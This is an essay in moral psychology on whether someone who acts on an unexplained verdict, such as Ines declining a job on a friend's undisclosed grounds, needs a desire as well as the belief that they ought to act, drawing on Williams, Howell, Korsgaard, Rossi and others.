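# Whether acting on unexplained testimony requires motivation or only a belief that one should act

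## What happens when someone acts on a verdict without knowing the grounds?

People often do things because someone has told them they should, without learning why. A patient stops taking a tablet on a doctor's word, or a client holds off signing because a lawyer has said to wait. Philosophers call learning from what others say testimony, and much of their work on it concerns ordinary facts, such as when one person may take another's word that the train leaves at six. An unexplained verdict is a statement that someone should do something, given without the grounds for it. A hearer who accepts one often goes further than believing it and acts. Perhaps the belief that they should act is enough to make them do so, or perhaps no belief, even one of this kind, moves people to act unless they also want something.

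The dispute goes back at least to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that reason alone could give rise to a motive. Unexplained verdicts have had only a small place in it; Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), mentioned actions done on the word of a trusted authority and set them aside as "secondary cases". But they are useful because they separate the conclusion that one should act from an understanding of why. Most of the time a person has both, and either could motivate them. Someone who gives up a seat on the bus to a woman on crutches has judged that they ought to, and has also seen the crutches. Someone who is told only that they should give up the seat can reach the same judgment without seeing the crutches.

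### Ines and Tom

An architecture firm offers Ines a job in a new office, and she plans to take it. Tom, a friend whose judgement she trusts, tells her she ought to turn it down. He has learned something in confidence and cannot say what. Ines believes him and writes to decline.

Suppose Tom knows that the firm will close the office within the year, and Ines does not. Tom's "ought" is the non-moral kind used in advice about a person's own life, whereas most of the literature on motivation deals with judgements of right and wrong. This difference matters less than it might seem, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), judgements about what is good for us, or about what we have reason to do, also tend to move us, and moral motivation is one instance of this wider phenomenon.

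### Reasons, beliefs and desires

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The coming closure is a normative reason for Ines to refuse. A motivating reason is a consideration for which an agent acts, and an agent's motivating reasons can differ from the normative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for it and her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but does not count in favour of the tax. In *Reasons and Motivation*, Parfit (1997) describes someone who fails to notice that a canal is frozen. They have a reason not to jump in, but it does not motivate them because they are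 unaware of it. Before Tom spoke, Ines was likewise unaware of her reason to refuse.

Some philosophers hold that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if the person knows it or could know it. On that view, it is doubtful that Ines ought to have refused before she heard from Tom. Others distinguish an "ought" that depends on all the facts from one that depends only on what the person knows. Advice is naturally understood in the first sense, so when Tom says that Ines ought to refuse, he is telling her what the facts favour, including the one he is keeping back.

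Ines's motivating reason can hardly be the closure, since she has never heard of it. It might be that Tom said she ought to refuse, or simply that she ought to refuse. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, describes two people, Sally and Bobby, who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Sally then tells the truth because lying is wrong, and Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so. Howell finds Sally's state of mind more natural, since someone who believes a thing on another person's word believes the thing itself, not merely that the other person said it. If that is right, Ines can refuse because she ought to, and Tom's word is the source of her belief but not part of her reason for acting.

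A well-known example resembles Ines's case. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates failed ones, and a party is waiting for him at home. A friend can tell him that there is a very good reason to go home and that she can't say what it is. Nate can sensibly go, but he cannot go *for the reason that* a party is waiting, because knowing about the party would spoil it. Ines, by contrast, could learn of the closure and it would count against the post just as much. Some philosophers reply that the party can motivate Nate indirectly, insofar as he goes home on the advice of a friend who knows about it. The closure would then motivate Ines through Tom. This stretches the notion of motivation considerably, because on most accounts an agent must at least believe a consideration to act on it.

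Motivating reasons in this sense are considerations, not states of mind, though the two are easily confused. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that, as he supposes, she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but he is not thinking about his own beliefs. Likewise, the question of whether Ines needs a desire is about which states of mind explain her refusal. She could need one even if she does not think about her own wants as she writes the letter.

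Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is at fault if it does not match the world, so if Ines discovers that Tom has confused two firms, that counts against her belief that she ought to refuse. Her desire for interesting work, by contrast, is not at fault if she doesn't have such work. Most beliefs also seem to move nobody by themselves. A person can be certain that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no inclination to take it, unless they think they have the infection and either want to be cured or judge that they ought to treat it. The belief that one ought to do something is harder to classify, because it looks like a belief and responds to evidence like one, yet seems to bear directly on action.

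How much the question matters depends on what "desire" covers. If it covers only cravings and wishes, it is easy to think of actions done without any desire. Williams preferred to speak of an agent's motivational set, which includes loyalties, projects, and dispositions of evaluation and feeling as well as desires. It would include Ines's attachment to Tom and a settled habit of doing what she thinks best. The claim that every action draws on something in the motivational set is much easier to defend than the claim that every action draws on a felt want, but it is also less informative.

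Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement. Suppose that Ines accepts Tom's word that she should refuse the contract, but signs it anyway because the salary is so good. On Donald Davidson's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), an agent is akratic if they act intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to them, and judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Ines meets all three conditions, yet she may still feel a strong pull towards refusing and a stronger one towards the money. So ordinary akrasia does not show that someone can judge that they should act and have no motivation at all to do it.

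### Two theses called internalism

The word "internalism" names several claims that link reasons or obligations to motivation, and *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes four. Two matter for Ines. Their labels come from Stephen Darwall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), an entry on internal and external reasons, explains the difference.

Existence internalism is the thesis that a person has a reason to act only if the reason connects suitably with their motivation. On this view, whether there is a reason for Ines to refuse depends partly on her own psychology. Judgement internalism is the thesis that whoever judges that they should act necessarily has some motivation to do so, perhaps only under certain conditions, such as being rational and not depressed. On this view, Ines doesn't really count as thinking that she should refuse unless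 she has some motivation to refuse, at least when any such conditions are met.

Neither existence internalism nor judgement internalism entails the other. Suppose Ines doesn't care about job security, intends to leave after six months anyway, and would not change her mind however carefully she thought it over. An existence internalist may then say that the closure gives her no reason to refuse. She could still believe Tom that she has one, and a judgement internalist will expect this mistaken judgement to come with some motivation. Suppose instead that she badly wants a job that will last. On Williams's version of existence internalism, she then had a reason to refuse before she met Tom, because people can have reasons they don't know about. It remains open whether believing that she has this reason guarantees any motivation, and this question bears most directly on what happens in her mind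 between hearing Tom and writing the letter.

### Commands, threats and explained advice

Tom could have brought about the same refusal in other ways, and some of them would tell us little about belief and motivation.

*Giving Practical Reasons* distinguishes two ways of giving someone a reason. In what Enoch calls robust reason-giving, a person gives someone a reason they did not have before, as when he asks someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that does not interest them. In epistemic reason-giving, a person makes someone aware of a reason they already had. Tom's verdict is an unusual case of the epistemic kind, because he tells Ines *that* there is a reason but not *what* it is. If he had kept quiet, the office would still be closing and the post would be just as bad a bet. An order, had Tom been in a position to give one, would have been more like the request, because the duty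 to obey begins when someone gives the order.

The contrast is less sharp on Joseph Raz's account of commands. As *How Requests Create Reasons* summarises it, a command creates a duty when, and because, obeying it makes people respond better to reasons that already apply to them. Such a commander is rather like Tom, whose word sums up considerations that the hearer cannot see. Still, a subordinate who carries out an order while thinking it foolish has done what the order required, whereas if Ines thinks Tom is wrong and declines the post to keep the peace, she has done what he recommended without accepting his verdict.

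Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star propose a view on which Tom's word does add a reason, since they hold that a reason to do something is simply evidence that one ought to do it. If Tom is reliable, his saying that Ines ought to refuse is evidence that she ought to, and so, on their account, a normative reason to refuse. It would still differ from an order, because it would lose its force as soon as Ines learned that Tom had his facts wrong.

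Offers and threats work differently again, by changing the person's situation. If Tom had promised Ines a better job or threatened to stop speaking to her, something she already cared about, her career or the friendship, would have given her a new reason to refuse. Hardly anyone doubts that a successful threat depends on a desire, so threats are a poor test of whether the belief that one should act can lead someone to act without a desire.

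Finally, if Tom had explained that the office was about to close, Ines could have weighed that against the salary, and the closure itself could have become her motivating reason. Howell defines deference as forming *and sustaining* a belief on the strength of someone's believing it. This definition rightly excludes cases where a person asks for advice and comes to see the reasons behind it, because the adviser's word prompted the belief but no longer sustains it. Ines does defer, because if she stopped trusting Tom, she would have nothing left to support her belief that she ought to refuse.

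Howell allows for deferring to one's own past self, as a person with amnesia might on finding out what they used to believe. Ines could have found an unexplained instruction in her own handwriting to refuse any offer from this firm, which she didn't remember writing. If the instruction would move her just as Tom did, then her refusal cannot depend on affection for Tom.

### Deferring in belief and deferring in action

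So far Ines has believed what Tom told her, but she could have acted on it without believing it. Howell imagines being unsure about clothes, asking his wife which shirt looks best on him and always wearing the one she recommends. He can act as though her judgement were true without forming any belief about whether the shirt does look best. Howell calls this active deference, or deferring in action, and contrasts it with doxastic deference, or deferring in belief, in which the person comes to hold the belief. He sees nothing wrong with wearing the recommended shirt, but thinks it would be strange for him to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he cannot see that it does.

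Ines could treat Tom as Howell imagines treating his wife, and write the same letter while having no view about whether she ought to refuse the post. Her sister couldn't tell from the letter whether Ines had deferred in belief or only in action, but might be able to tell from her later conduct. If her sister asked what someone in her place should do, Ines would say that she ought to refuse if she had deferred in belief, but only that Tom thinks so if she had deferred just in action.

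Even Ines's own words could mislead. The philosopher R. M. Hare noticed that people sometimes use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense. They mean only that those whose opinion counts would say one ought to do something, and they make no judgement of their own. Someone who has just heard an unexplained verdict is unusually likely to talk like this, since another person's judgement is all they have to go on. If Ines says "I know I ought to refuse", she might be stating her own conclusion or only reporting Tom's.

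If Ines defers only in action, she has no belief that she ought to refuse, so something else must motivate her, perhaps a wish to please Tom or a policy of following his advice on careers. She may also think that she ought to follow his advice, in which case she does have a normative belief, though a different one. It makes sense to ask whether the belief that she ought to refuse was enough to motivate her only if she defers in belief.

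### Three answers

Take Ines, then, as deferring in belief. She judges that she ought to refuse, she does not know why, and she refuses. There are three main accounts of what moved her:

1. Her belief that she ought to refuse moved her by itself, without help from any desire that she already had.
2. Her belief moved her only because she also had a separate desire, for instance to do whatever she ought to do, or to keep her career safe.
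3. Her state of mind would not have been a genuine judgement that she ought to refuse unless some motivation to refuse had come with it.

The claim that a separate desire is always necessary is part of the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that every intentional action requires both a desire and a belief, and that no belief produces a desire on its own. The claim about genuine judgement is judgement internalism, which is not a straightforward rival to the other two claims. Someone who accepts it can think that the judgement is a belief that can move people unaided, or can deny that it is a belief at all. Noncognitivists take the second view because they think that calling an act right expresses a desire or something like one.

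People who think a belief alone can move someone to act disagree about how it does so. Some say the belief moves the person directly. Others say it produces a new desire, and the belief and desire then move the person together. On the second view, Ines wants to refuse by the time she sits down to write, although she didn't need that desire when Tom began to speak.

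## Why did Bernard Williams think that believing one has a reason brings motivation with it?

Williams argued that a person has a reason to act only if something in their own motivation supports it. In doing so, he allowed that believing one has a reason brings some motivation with it. He found this plausible in itself, and thought that otherwise a reason that did not already appeal to someone could never explain what they did. But he had in mind people who know what their reason is, and Ines knows only that she has one.

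### Gin, petrol and the motivational set

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams distinguishes two interpretations of a sentence such as "Ines has a reason to refuse". On the internal interpretation, the sentence is true only if refusing would serve some motive Ines has. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever her motives are.

Williams rejects the simplest internal account, on which people have a reason to do anything that would satisfy one of their desires, because of cases like this one. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. He wants to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, but it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if they are wrong to think that the action would satisfy it. The man's desire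 to drink what is in this bottle rests on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it.

If the man drinks anyway, he does so because he wanted gin and thought this was gin, which is the same explanation we would give if the bottle had held gin. So what he has reason to do depends on what is actually in the bottle, but we explain what he does by what he thinks is in it.

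Williams adds that a fact someone doesn't know can give them a reason to act only if it bears fairly directly on the action. Otherwise we would just say that they *would* have a reason if they knew it. The office's closing probably meets this condition, because it would end the job that Ines is about to accept.

Deliberation can also change a person's motivational set, and Williams understands deliberation broadly. It includes finding the cheapest or most pleasant way to get what one wants, fitting several aims into one day, and deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome vividly can also create a desire or remove one. So Ines might care nothing for job security today and still have an internal reason to refuse, if thinking properly about having to look for work again within the year would make her care about it.

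### Owen Wingrave and belief as the link

Williams takes his main example from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from his own motives would never lead him to enlist. If his relatives know this and still say that there is a reason for him to join, they must mean it in the external sense.

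Williams thinks that any reason for action must be capable of being someone's reason for acting on a particular occasion, and that it would then help to explain the action. Suppose that Owen has an external reason to enlist. He had it even when he had no motivation to enlist, so the reason alone cannot explain his enlisting later. Something has to connect it with his psychology, and the obvious candidate is belief. If he came to believe that his family's military tradition was a reason for him to join, that belief could help to explain why he did.

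Williams says that people sometimes act because they believe there is a reason to, without any belief about what it is. They may be relying on the unexplained verdict of an authority they trust, or they may remember that they once knew of a reason but not what it was. He notes that reasons for belief are similar. Someone can accept a theorem, for instance, because a mathematician vouches for it or because they remember having followed the proof years ago. But Williams calls all such cases secondary to the basic one, in which a person acts because they believe that some particular consideration is a reason.

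Williams doesn't argue for this ranking. It is plausible if it means that the secondary cases depend on basic ones, because Tom can vouch for a reason only if he, or someone he is relying on, knows what it is. But that dependence doesn't show that a belief motivates people less, or differently, when they don't know the reason. People often act as firmly on a conclusion they have taken from someone else as on one they have worked out themselves.

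Williams then returns to the basic case and asks whether believing that a consideration is a reason provides a motivation, or even constitutes one. If it does neither, the belief does not connect Owen's supposed reason with anything he might do, so Williams grants that it does one or the other. He thinks this plausible as long as the connection is loose enough to allow for akrasia, so that Owen could believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, feel some pull towards enlisting, and still stay at home.

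Williams also says that a man who believes that considerations of family honour are reasons will have a disposition to act on them, along with dispositions of approval, sentiment and emotional reaction. A motivational set consists of such things. So once Owen has the belief, he appears to have an *internal* reason to enlist, and we can no longer use his state of mind to explain what an external reason would be.

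Williams leaves open whether the belief produces these dispositions or whether having them is part of holding the belief. If the belief produces them, then a belief can create motivation, as some philosophers say of Ines. If having them is part of holding the belief, then nobody can hold it without some motivation, as judgement internalists say. The concession seems to rule out a person who sincerely believes that something is a reason for them but is wholly unmoved by it, as the amoralist is supposed to be by judgements of right and wrong.

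### Does the concession cover Ines?

Ines believes only that there is some reason or other, so her case lacks much of what makes the concession plausible. We readily credit the believer in family honour with some motivation because we imagine him admiring the soldiers in his family and feeling ashamed at the thought of letting them down. Ines has never heard of the closure, so she can neither have such feelings about it nor weigh it. *Internal and external reasons* makes clear that having a reason to do something does not mean having most reason to do it, and Williams declines to assume that "there is a reason" is equivalent to "ought". Ines must therefore take Tom's word both that there is a reason and that it outweighs the salary and everything else she likes about the job.

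On the other hand, Williams never denies that people in her position act. He says they act *because* they believe there is a reason, which would be an odd thing to say if the belief played no part in motivating them. But the belief might be only part of their motivation, alongside loyalty to the adviser or a habit of taking advice.

Williams's account of reasons suggests one way Ines's belief could motivate her. If Tom means that she has an internal reason to refuse, he implies that refusing would serve something she already cares about. He doesn't say what, but she may be moved just by hearing that something she cares about is at stake. Similarly, a parent who hears that one of their children is ill worries immediately, even before hearing which one.

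On this explanation, she does need motivations of her own, though no particular one. It also implies that an unexplained verdict will affect people differently depending on what sort of reason they think is meant. Suppose an uncle tells Owen only that there is a reason for him to enlist. If Owen thinks his uncle is thinking of Owen's interests, he may suppose the army would get him something he wants, and feel some inclination to join. If he thinks his uncle is concerned only with the family's pride, he may agree that there is "a reason" in his family's sense and feel no inclination at all. It is unclear whether Owen would then believe that *he* had a reason, or only that his relatives would say so.

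### The argument against external reasons

Having granted that belief motivates, Williams uses the point against his opponents. His argument goes like this:

1. Take someone like Owen, whose existing motives would not lead him to enlist however well he deliberated.
2. If he came to believe that he had a reason to enlist, he would gain a motivation that he did not have before.
3. He might gain it in a way that had nothing to do with the truth of the belief, for example through his family's moving speeches. So a defender of external reasons must say that Owen would gain the motivation *because* he came to believe that he had the reason, and that he would come to believe this through considering the matter correctly.
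4. Williams takes this to mean deliberating correctly. An external reason statement would then imply that Owen would become motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, whatever motivations he started with.
5. But deliberation has to start from motivations that a person already has. If Owen's led to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along, and if they did not, he had nothing to deliberate from.

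Williams concludes that external reason statements are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. People can still sensibly call someone cruel or imprudent for not acting, but he thinks it is "bluff" to suggest that they are irrational.

His concession supplies the second step. If believing that one has a reason brought no motivation, Owen would have gained no new motive when he changed his mind, and defenders of external reasons would have nothing to explain. But the conclusion concerns whether external reason statements are true, not whether people who believe them act. On Stephen Finlay's reading of Williams, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Owen's belief that the family tradition is a reason may well move him to enlist and explain why he does, even though the belief is false. Likewise, Ines could have acted on Tom's word even if he had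 been talking about an external reason and no external reasons existed.

On Finlay's reading, Williams needs only the claim that a person's reasons depend on their dispositions to be motivated, so he would have no view on whether Ines needs a desire in any narrower sense. Many philosophers have instead taken him to argue that a reason must be able to motivate, that motivation requires a desire, and that reasons therefore require desires. That argument relies on the Humean theory of motivation, so it cannot persuade anyone who thinks that a belief about reasons can motivate people without a desire.

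### A general disposition to do what there is reason to do

Williams himself considers the reply that a rational agent may simply be someone with a general disposition to do whatever they believe there is reason for them to do. If Owen has had this disposition all along, coming to believe that he has a reason to enlist will motivate him, even though none of his earlier motives had anything to do with the army.

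Williams answers that this reply "merely puts off the problem". He had asked what someone believes when they believe they have an external reason, and how that belief could be true. The reply combines the belief with a standing desire to do what there is reason to do, but that desire takes for granted the idea that needed explaining. Similarly, a man disposed to do whatever the stars favour will pack his bags once he believes they favour travel, but his disposition does not explain what it would be for the stars to favour travel, or show that they ever do.

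This seems right as an answer to someone who defends external reasons, but it gives no grounds for doubting that people have the disposition. The difficulty Williams raises also needn't arise for Ines. Tom's claim can be an ordinary one about her internal reasons, which is true because the office is about to close and she wants a job that lasts. A general disposition to act on beliefs of that kind would then explain her refusal rather well, since she already had the disposition when Tom provided the belief.

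It is harder to say whether the disposition is a desire. Williams would place it in Ines's motivational set, and he allows "desire" as a formal term for anything in that set. In that sense, Ines acts on a belief together with a separate and very general desire, much like a desire to do what is right as such. But the disposition might instead be part of being rational, like the disposition to accept what obviously follows from one's beliefs. Someone who accepts a conclusion because it follows from their premises doesn't need an extra desire to accept whatever follows. If Ines's disposition is like that, saying that she has it adds little to saying that her beliefs about what she has reason to do can move her.

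### Conversion and practical rationality

McDowell (1995), in *Might there be external reasons?*, challenges the fourth step of Williams's argument, which equates considering a matter correctly with deliberating correctly. He thinks a person may come to see a reason through something more like conversion, a change of outlook that they could not have reached by reasoning from what they cared about before. Owen might come to see his family's tradition as a reason to enlist, and be right, without having reasoned his way there from his old motives.

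Williams had conceded that there is no sharp line between rational thought and conversion. He thought this didn't harm his account, since it meant only that it would sometimes be unclear whether a person had an internal reason. For McDowell, though, whether Owen's new outlook is correct depends on what would motivate an ideally virtuous person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and not on how Owen came by it.

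Williams replied that people sometimes have reasons because they are not fully virtuous. The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of objection with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might hit his opponent with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. He has a good reason to stay where he is, but that reason would not move a perfectly rational player, who would be in no danger of hitting anyone. The example is about rationality, but the same could be said of a virtuous player, so McDowell needs some way to allow for a person's actual failings. Michael Smith suggests asking what an idealised version of the player would want his actual, angry self to do, rather than what the idealised version would do in his place.

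McDowell describes the content of a belief in an external reason without mentioning deliberation, so it is not obvious that he merely postpones the problem. He gives up the accusation of irrationality, because someone who has not undergone a conversion need not have made any mistake in their reasoning. But his account does little to help us understand Ines. A convert responds to a particular consideration that they now see in a new light, whereas Ines has been shown nothing to respond to. Suppose a teacher tells Owen that there is a reason to join the army which he will appreciate only after a year as a soldier. If he joins because of what the teacher said, he may later have his conversion, but it cannot explain why he joined.

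Christine Korsgaard gave a different reply in 1986, holding that reasons have to motivate us only insofar as we are rational. If a reason doesn't motivate someone, they may be irrational, so their indifference doesn't show that they lack the reason. Being rational may also itself involve having certain motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard's view is that rational agents are consistently motivated by general principles that make up their conception of their own practical identity. If all rational people have such principles, Owen may have more motives to deliberate from than Williams supposed.

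This would also make the idea of a general disposition to act on reasons more definite, since believing that one has a reason could amount to believing that these principles support the action. Korsgaard then has to say what the principles are. If "rational" means only "moved by whatever reasons one has", it is trivially true that reasons move rational people, and Owen's relatives could accuse him of irrationality as readily as anyone. She tries to say something more substantial with her account of practical identity. That account doesn't by itself show that a rational person must care about military honour, or even about morality, so the dispute with Williams becomes one about which principles, if any, every rational person must accept.

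Korsgaard's view suits Ines much better than McDowell's. Insofar as she is rational, believing that she has a reason to refuse will give her some motivation to refuse, whether or not Tom tells her what the reason is.

### Nate and elusive reasons

When Williams calls cases like Ines's secondary, he suggests that something fuller lies behind them. Tom could tell Ines about the closure if he were free to, and she could then act on it directly. Nate, who loves surprise parties, can't act directly on the fact that one is waiting in his living room, because it stops being a reason for him once he finds out about it. Philosophers call such reasons elusive. The example comes from Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007).

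So in Nate's case an unexplained verdict is more than a substitute for an explained one. Whoever advises him must still know about the party, and in that sense his acting on their word depends on someone's grasp of a particular consideration, though that person cannot be Nate himself.

The example also threatens Williams's assumption that any reason for someone to act could be *their* reason for acting. Rossi (2021), in *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint*, defines the motivational constraint as the claim that a consideration is a normative reason for someone only if it is logically possible for them to act for that reason, or at least to be moved to do so. As Robertson describes the thought behind this kind of thesis, a reason that really favours a person's doing something should be one they could act in light of.

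Rossi's argument turns on what it takes for the party to move Nate in the relevant way. There must be a possible situation in which all of the following hold:

- the party is a normative reason for Nate to go in;
- Nate believes that there is a party;
- he regards it as a reason to go in; and
- this belief and this attitude cause him, in the normal way, to be moved to go in.

But the first two conditions cannot both be met, so no possible situation meets all four. Either the party was never a reason for Nate, or the motivational constraint is false.

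Dropping the first condition would weaken the constraint so much that it would rule out very little. It would then be enough that the thought of a party could move Nate in some situation, even one where it gave him no reason to go in. As Rossi points out, almost any consideration could move someone in some circumstances.

### Can the constraint survive?

Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, argues that Nate *can* act for the reason that there is a party. Sinclair imagines that LeTrain, a reliable friend who knows about the party, tells Nate only that he has a reason to go into the living room. Nate believes him and goes in. Had there been no party, LeTrain would have said nothing and Nate would have stayed where he was. A chain of good reasoning also connects the party to Nate's action, although LeTrain did part of the reasoning.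 Sinclair connects this with the secondary cases Williams describes, in which someone remembers that they had a reason but has forgotten what it was. The person's past self does what LeTrain does for Nate.

On this account, an agent can act for a reason if they believe either in the particular consideration or just that there is a reason, provided their belief is suitably sensitive to the facts. Ines would count as refusing because of the closure. Sinclair also considers a more permissive account, on which it is enough that *someone* has the consideration in mind and that their grasp of it brings about the action. Tate, for example, likes aimless walks and delights in coming across spiders' webs on them. There are webs in a nearby glade, but advice to go there would make her walk purposeful and spoil it. Her friend Loco knows she tends to drift towards well-lit paths, so he lights the one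 that leads to the glade. Sinclair suggests it isn't obvious that Tate fails to act for the reason that there are webs in the glade.

Rossi attacks this more permissive account with another story about Nate and LeTrain. They are out drinking on the night before a surprise party, and Nate needs to get home to sleep. LeTrain tells him that their taxi is going to another bar, when it is really going home, and Nate climbs in. LeTrain is acting on the fact that the taxi will take Nate home, but it is very odd to say that Nate gets in *for the reason that* it will take him home, since he thinks it is going elsewhere. This objection has less force against the stricter account, because Ines acts on an honest, true report that there is a reason, whereas Nate acts on a false belief about which reason he has.

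Rossi's further objections apply to honest advice too. Suppose a demon will injure someone unless Nate is surprised within half an hour. LeTrain knows this and tells Nate there is a reason to go into the living room, without mentioning that it is a moral one. Nate goes in. If he acted for the morally right reason, he would seem to deserve moral credit for preventing an injury, though he had no idea that anyone was in danger. Rossi concludes that it is better to divide the explanation between the two friends. LeTrain acts for the reason that there is a party or a demon, and Nate acts because he believes there is a reason to go in. Rossi doesn't claim that this refutes Sinclair, since different notions of acting for a reason might suit different purposes. But the division also seems the more natural way to describe Ines. If the firm were about to poison a river and Tom told her only that she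 had a reason to turn the job down, we would not praise her for concern about the river.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge try to find a reason that Nate can both know about and act on. When he follows his friend's advice, he can act for the reason that going in will promote the worthwhile ends that the advice tracks. They argue that, in the circumstances, this is the same fact as the fact that he will be pleasantly surprised if he goes in, so in acting on one he acts on the other. Rossi replies that reasons for acting are more finely divided than facts in the world. Lois Lane may climb to a rooftop because Superman is there, and not because Clark Kent is there, although Superman is Clark Kent. Her reason depends on how she thinks of him. Nate likewise thinks of his friend's advice and not of a pleasant surprise.

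Rossi pieces together a further strategy from remarks by McKeever and Ridge and by Hille Paakkunainen, though none of them defends it in quite this form. It relaxes the constraint, so that a person need only be able to act on some reason *related* to the elusive one. For instance, Nate could go in because he will be pleased if he does, which is a reason only because of the party. The two reasons overlap, so together they favour going in no more strongly than either does alone. Similarly, if an action would destroy a village's only productive field, and destroying the field would cause great suffering, these two facts do not add up to twice the reason against it. If a person can act on at least one reason from every such cluster, they can perhaps respond to everything that matters in their situation. Rossi replies that overlapping reasons can still matter in different ways, because they explain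 different things. Nate would be pleased partly because he enjoys surprise parties and partly because there is one next door, and he can grasp only the first of these.

Finally, Rossi describes a reason that even unexplained advice would destroy. Suppose someone likes kicking cans down the road, but only when they think they have no reason to. Their liking it seems to be a reason to kick the can in front of them, but if LeTrain told them they had a reason to kick it, they would no longer have one. Rossi argues that kicking a can for no reason can still be intentional, just as someone assembling furniture can intentionally pick up one of several identical screws without having a reason to choose that one. The can example shows that unexplained verdicts are limited in how they can guide people, but it may not defeat Sinclair's most permissive account, since a friend could silently put the can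 in the person's path, much as Loco lights the way for Tate.

Rossi concludes that elusive reasons seriously challenge the constraint, but that it may be defensible in some other way. *Must Your Reasons Move You?* (Engel-Hawbecker 2024) and *Normative reasons and motivational capacities* (Caldas 2024) later discuss whether reasons must be able to move people. Caldas defends elusive reasons against several philosophers who doubt that there are any. Kieran Setiya and others have suggested that the party is not a reason for Nate to *do* anything. It could be a reason for him to be glad if he goes in, or a reason for his friends to invite him. Caldas answers that one could say the same about Williams's bottle of petrol. The petrol gives the man a reason to be glad if someone stops him from drinking, but nobody infers that it gives him no reason to refrain from drinking.

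Setiya also proposes that a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if they can do it because of that fact, which would exclude elusive reasons. This principle explains why nobody has a reason to *be* six feet tall, however happy it would make them. Caldas thinks a weaker principle explains this just as well, namely that people have reasons only for things they can do for *some* reason. Nobody can be six feet tall for a reason. Nate can walk into a room for many reasons, so the weaker principle doesn't rule out his having an elusive reason to do so.

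A more difficult objection, from Benjamin Kiesewetter and Paakkunainen, is that if someone ought to do something, they must be able to conclude this from the reasons that make it so. Caldas imagines that Nate misses his party for a dull family lunch and hears about it the next day. Nate might well say that he should have gone home, and the party would make this true even though he could not have known about it in time. Caldas also compares Nate with someone choosing between philosophy and art, who cannot know in advance that they would succeed at one of them, though that success might later justify the choice. The comparison is not very close, because a reliable fortune-teller could have told that person about their future success without affecting whether it was a reason, but nobody could have told Nate about the party. The family lunch example is more persuasive, and it suggests that at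 least one ordinary sense of "ought" depends on facts that the agent cannot use.

Sinclair and Rossi both accept that Nate walks into the room because he believes he has a reason to. Neither sets out to determine whether this belief can move him without a desire. If a desire is also needed, it can't be Nate's love of surprise parties working in the usual way, even though that love is what makes the party a reason for him. If he went in because he wanted a surprise party and thought he would find one there, he would already have guessed the secret. Any desire that moves him must be more general, such as a wish for his life to go well or a disposition to do what he has reason to do.

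## Can someone judge that they should act and feel no pull to do it?

The akratic Ines felt some pull towards refusing the job, though she signed for the money. A different Ines might believe Tom and feel no such pull. She is sure that she ought to decline, and she would tell her sister to do the same in her position. The salary doesn't tempt her, so she would lose nothing she cares about by declining. But when the firm sends her a form with one box for accepting and another for declining, she has no inclination to tick one rather than the other, and she ticks "accept" because it comes first.

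Externalists about motivation think this could happen just as described. Judgement internalists think that either the description is wrong or something is wrong with Ines. Both sides accept the pattern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which people are usually motivated to do what they judge right, and their motivation usually shifts when they change their minds. If Tom rang to say that he had confused two firms, most people in Ines's place would lose their motivation to decline. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* states both positions for normative judgements in general, so they also apply to Ines's judgement about her career.

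The word "pull" suggests a feeling, but people can be motivated without one. Someone walking home from work is motivated to get there, though they may feel nothing in particular about it. If Ines felt nothing and ticked "decline" because she thought she ought to, no internalist would object. But internalists find it hard to accept that her judgement could make no difference at all to what she is inclined to do.

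### The amoralist

Unconditional internalism is the thesis that, necessarily, anyone who judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it, whatever their state of mind. If this is right, Ines has not judged that she ought to decline. She may be insincere or confused, or mean something else by the words.

The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who judges that acts are right or wrong but doesn't care. *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (Bromwich 2013) discusses a case from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. Virginia, who has risked her own position to help someone similar, tells him that he has a moral obligation to do it. Patrick agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he never shows any regret. Externalists take him at his word and think he has made a moral judgement but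 has no desire to act morally. They can say much the same about Ines, that her judgement is complete and she lacks only a suitable desire.

Internalists often reply, following Hare, that amoralists use "wrong" only in the inverted-commas sense, to report what other people call wrong. This reply fits Ines, who is relying on Tom, better than it fits Patrick. But internalists need some evidence for it other than her lack of motivation, or they could dismiss any counterexample in the same way. The other evidence suggests that Ines is stating her own view. She gives her sister the same advice in her own voice, and if she learned that Tom had confused two firms, she would say that she had been mistaken, not just that Tom had been.

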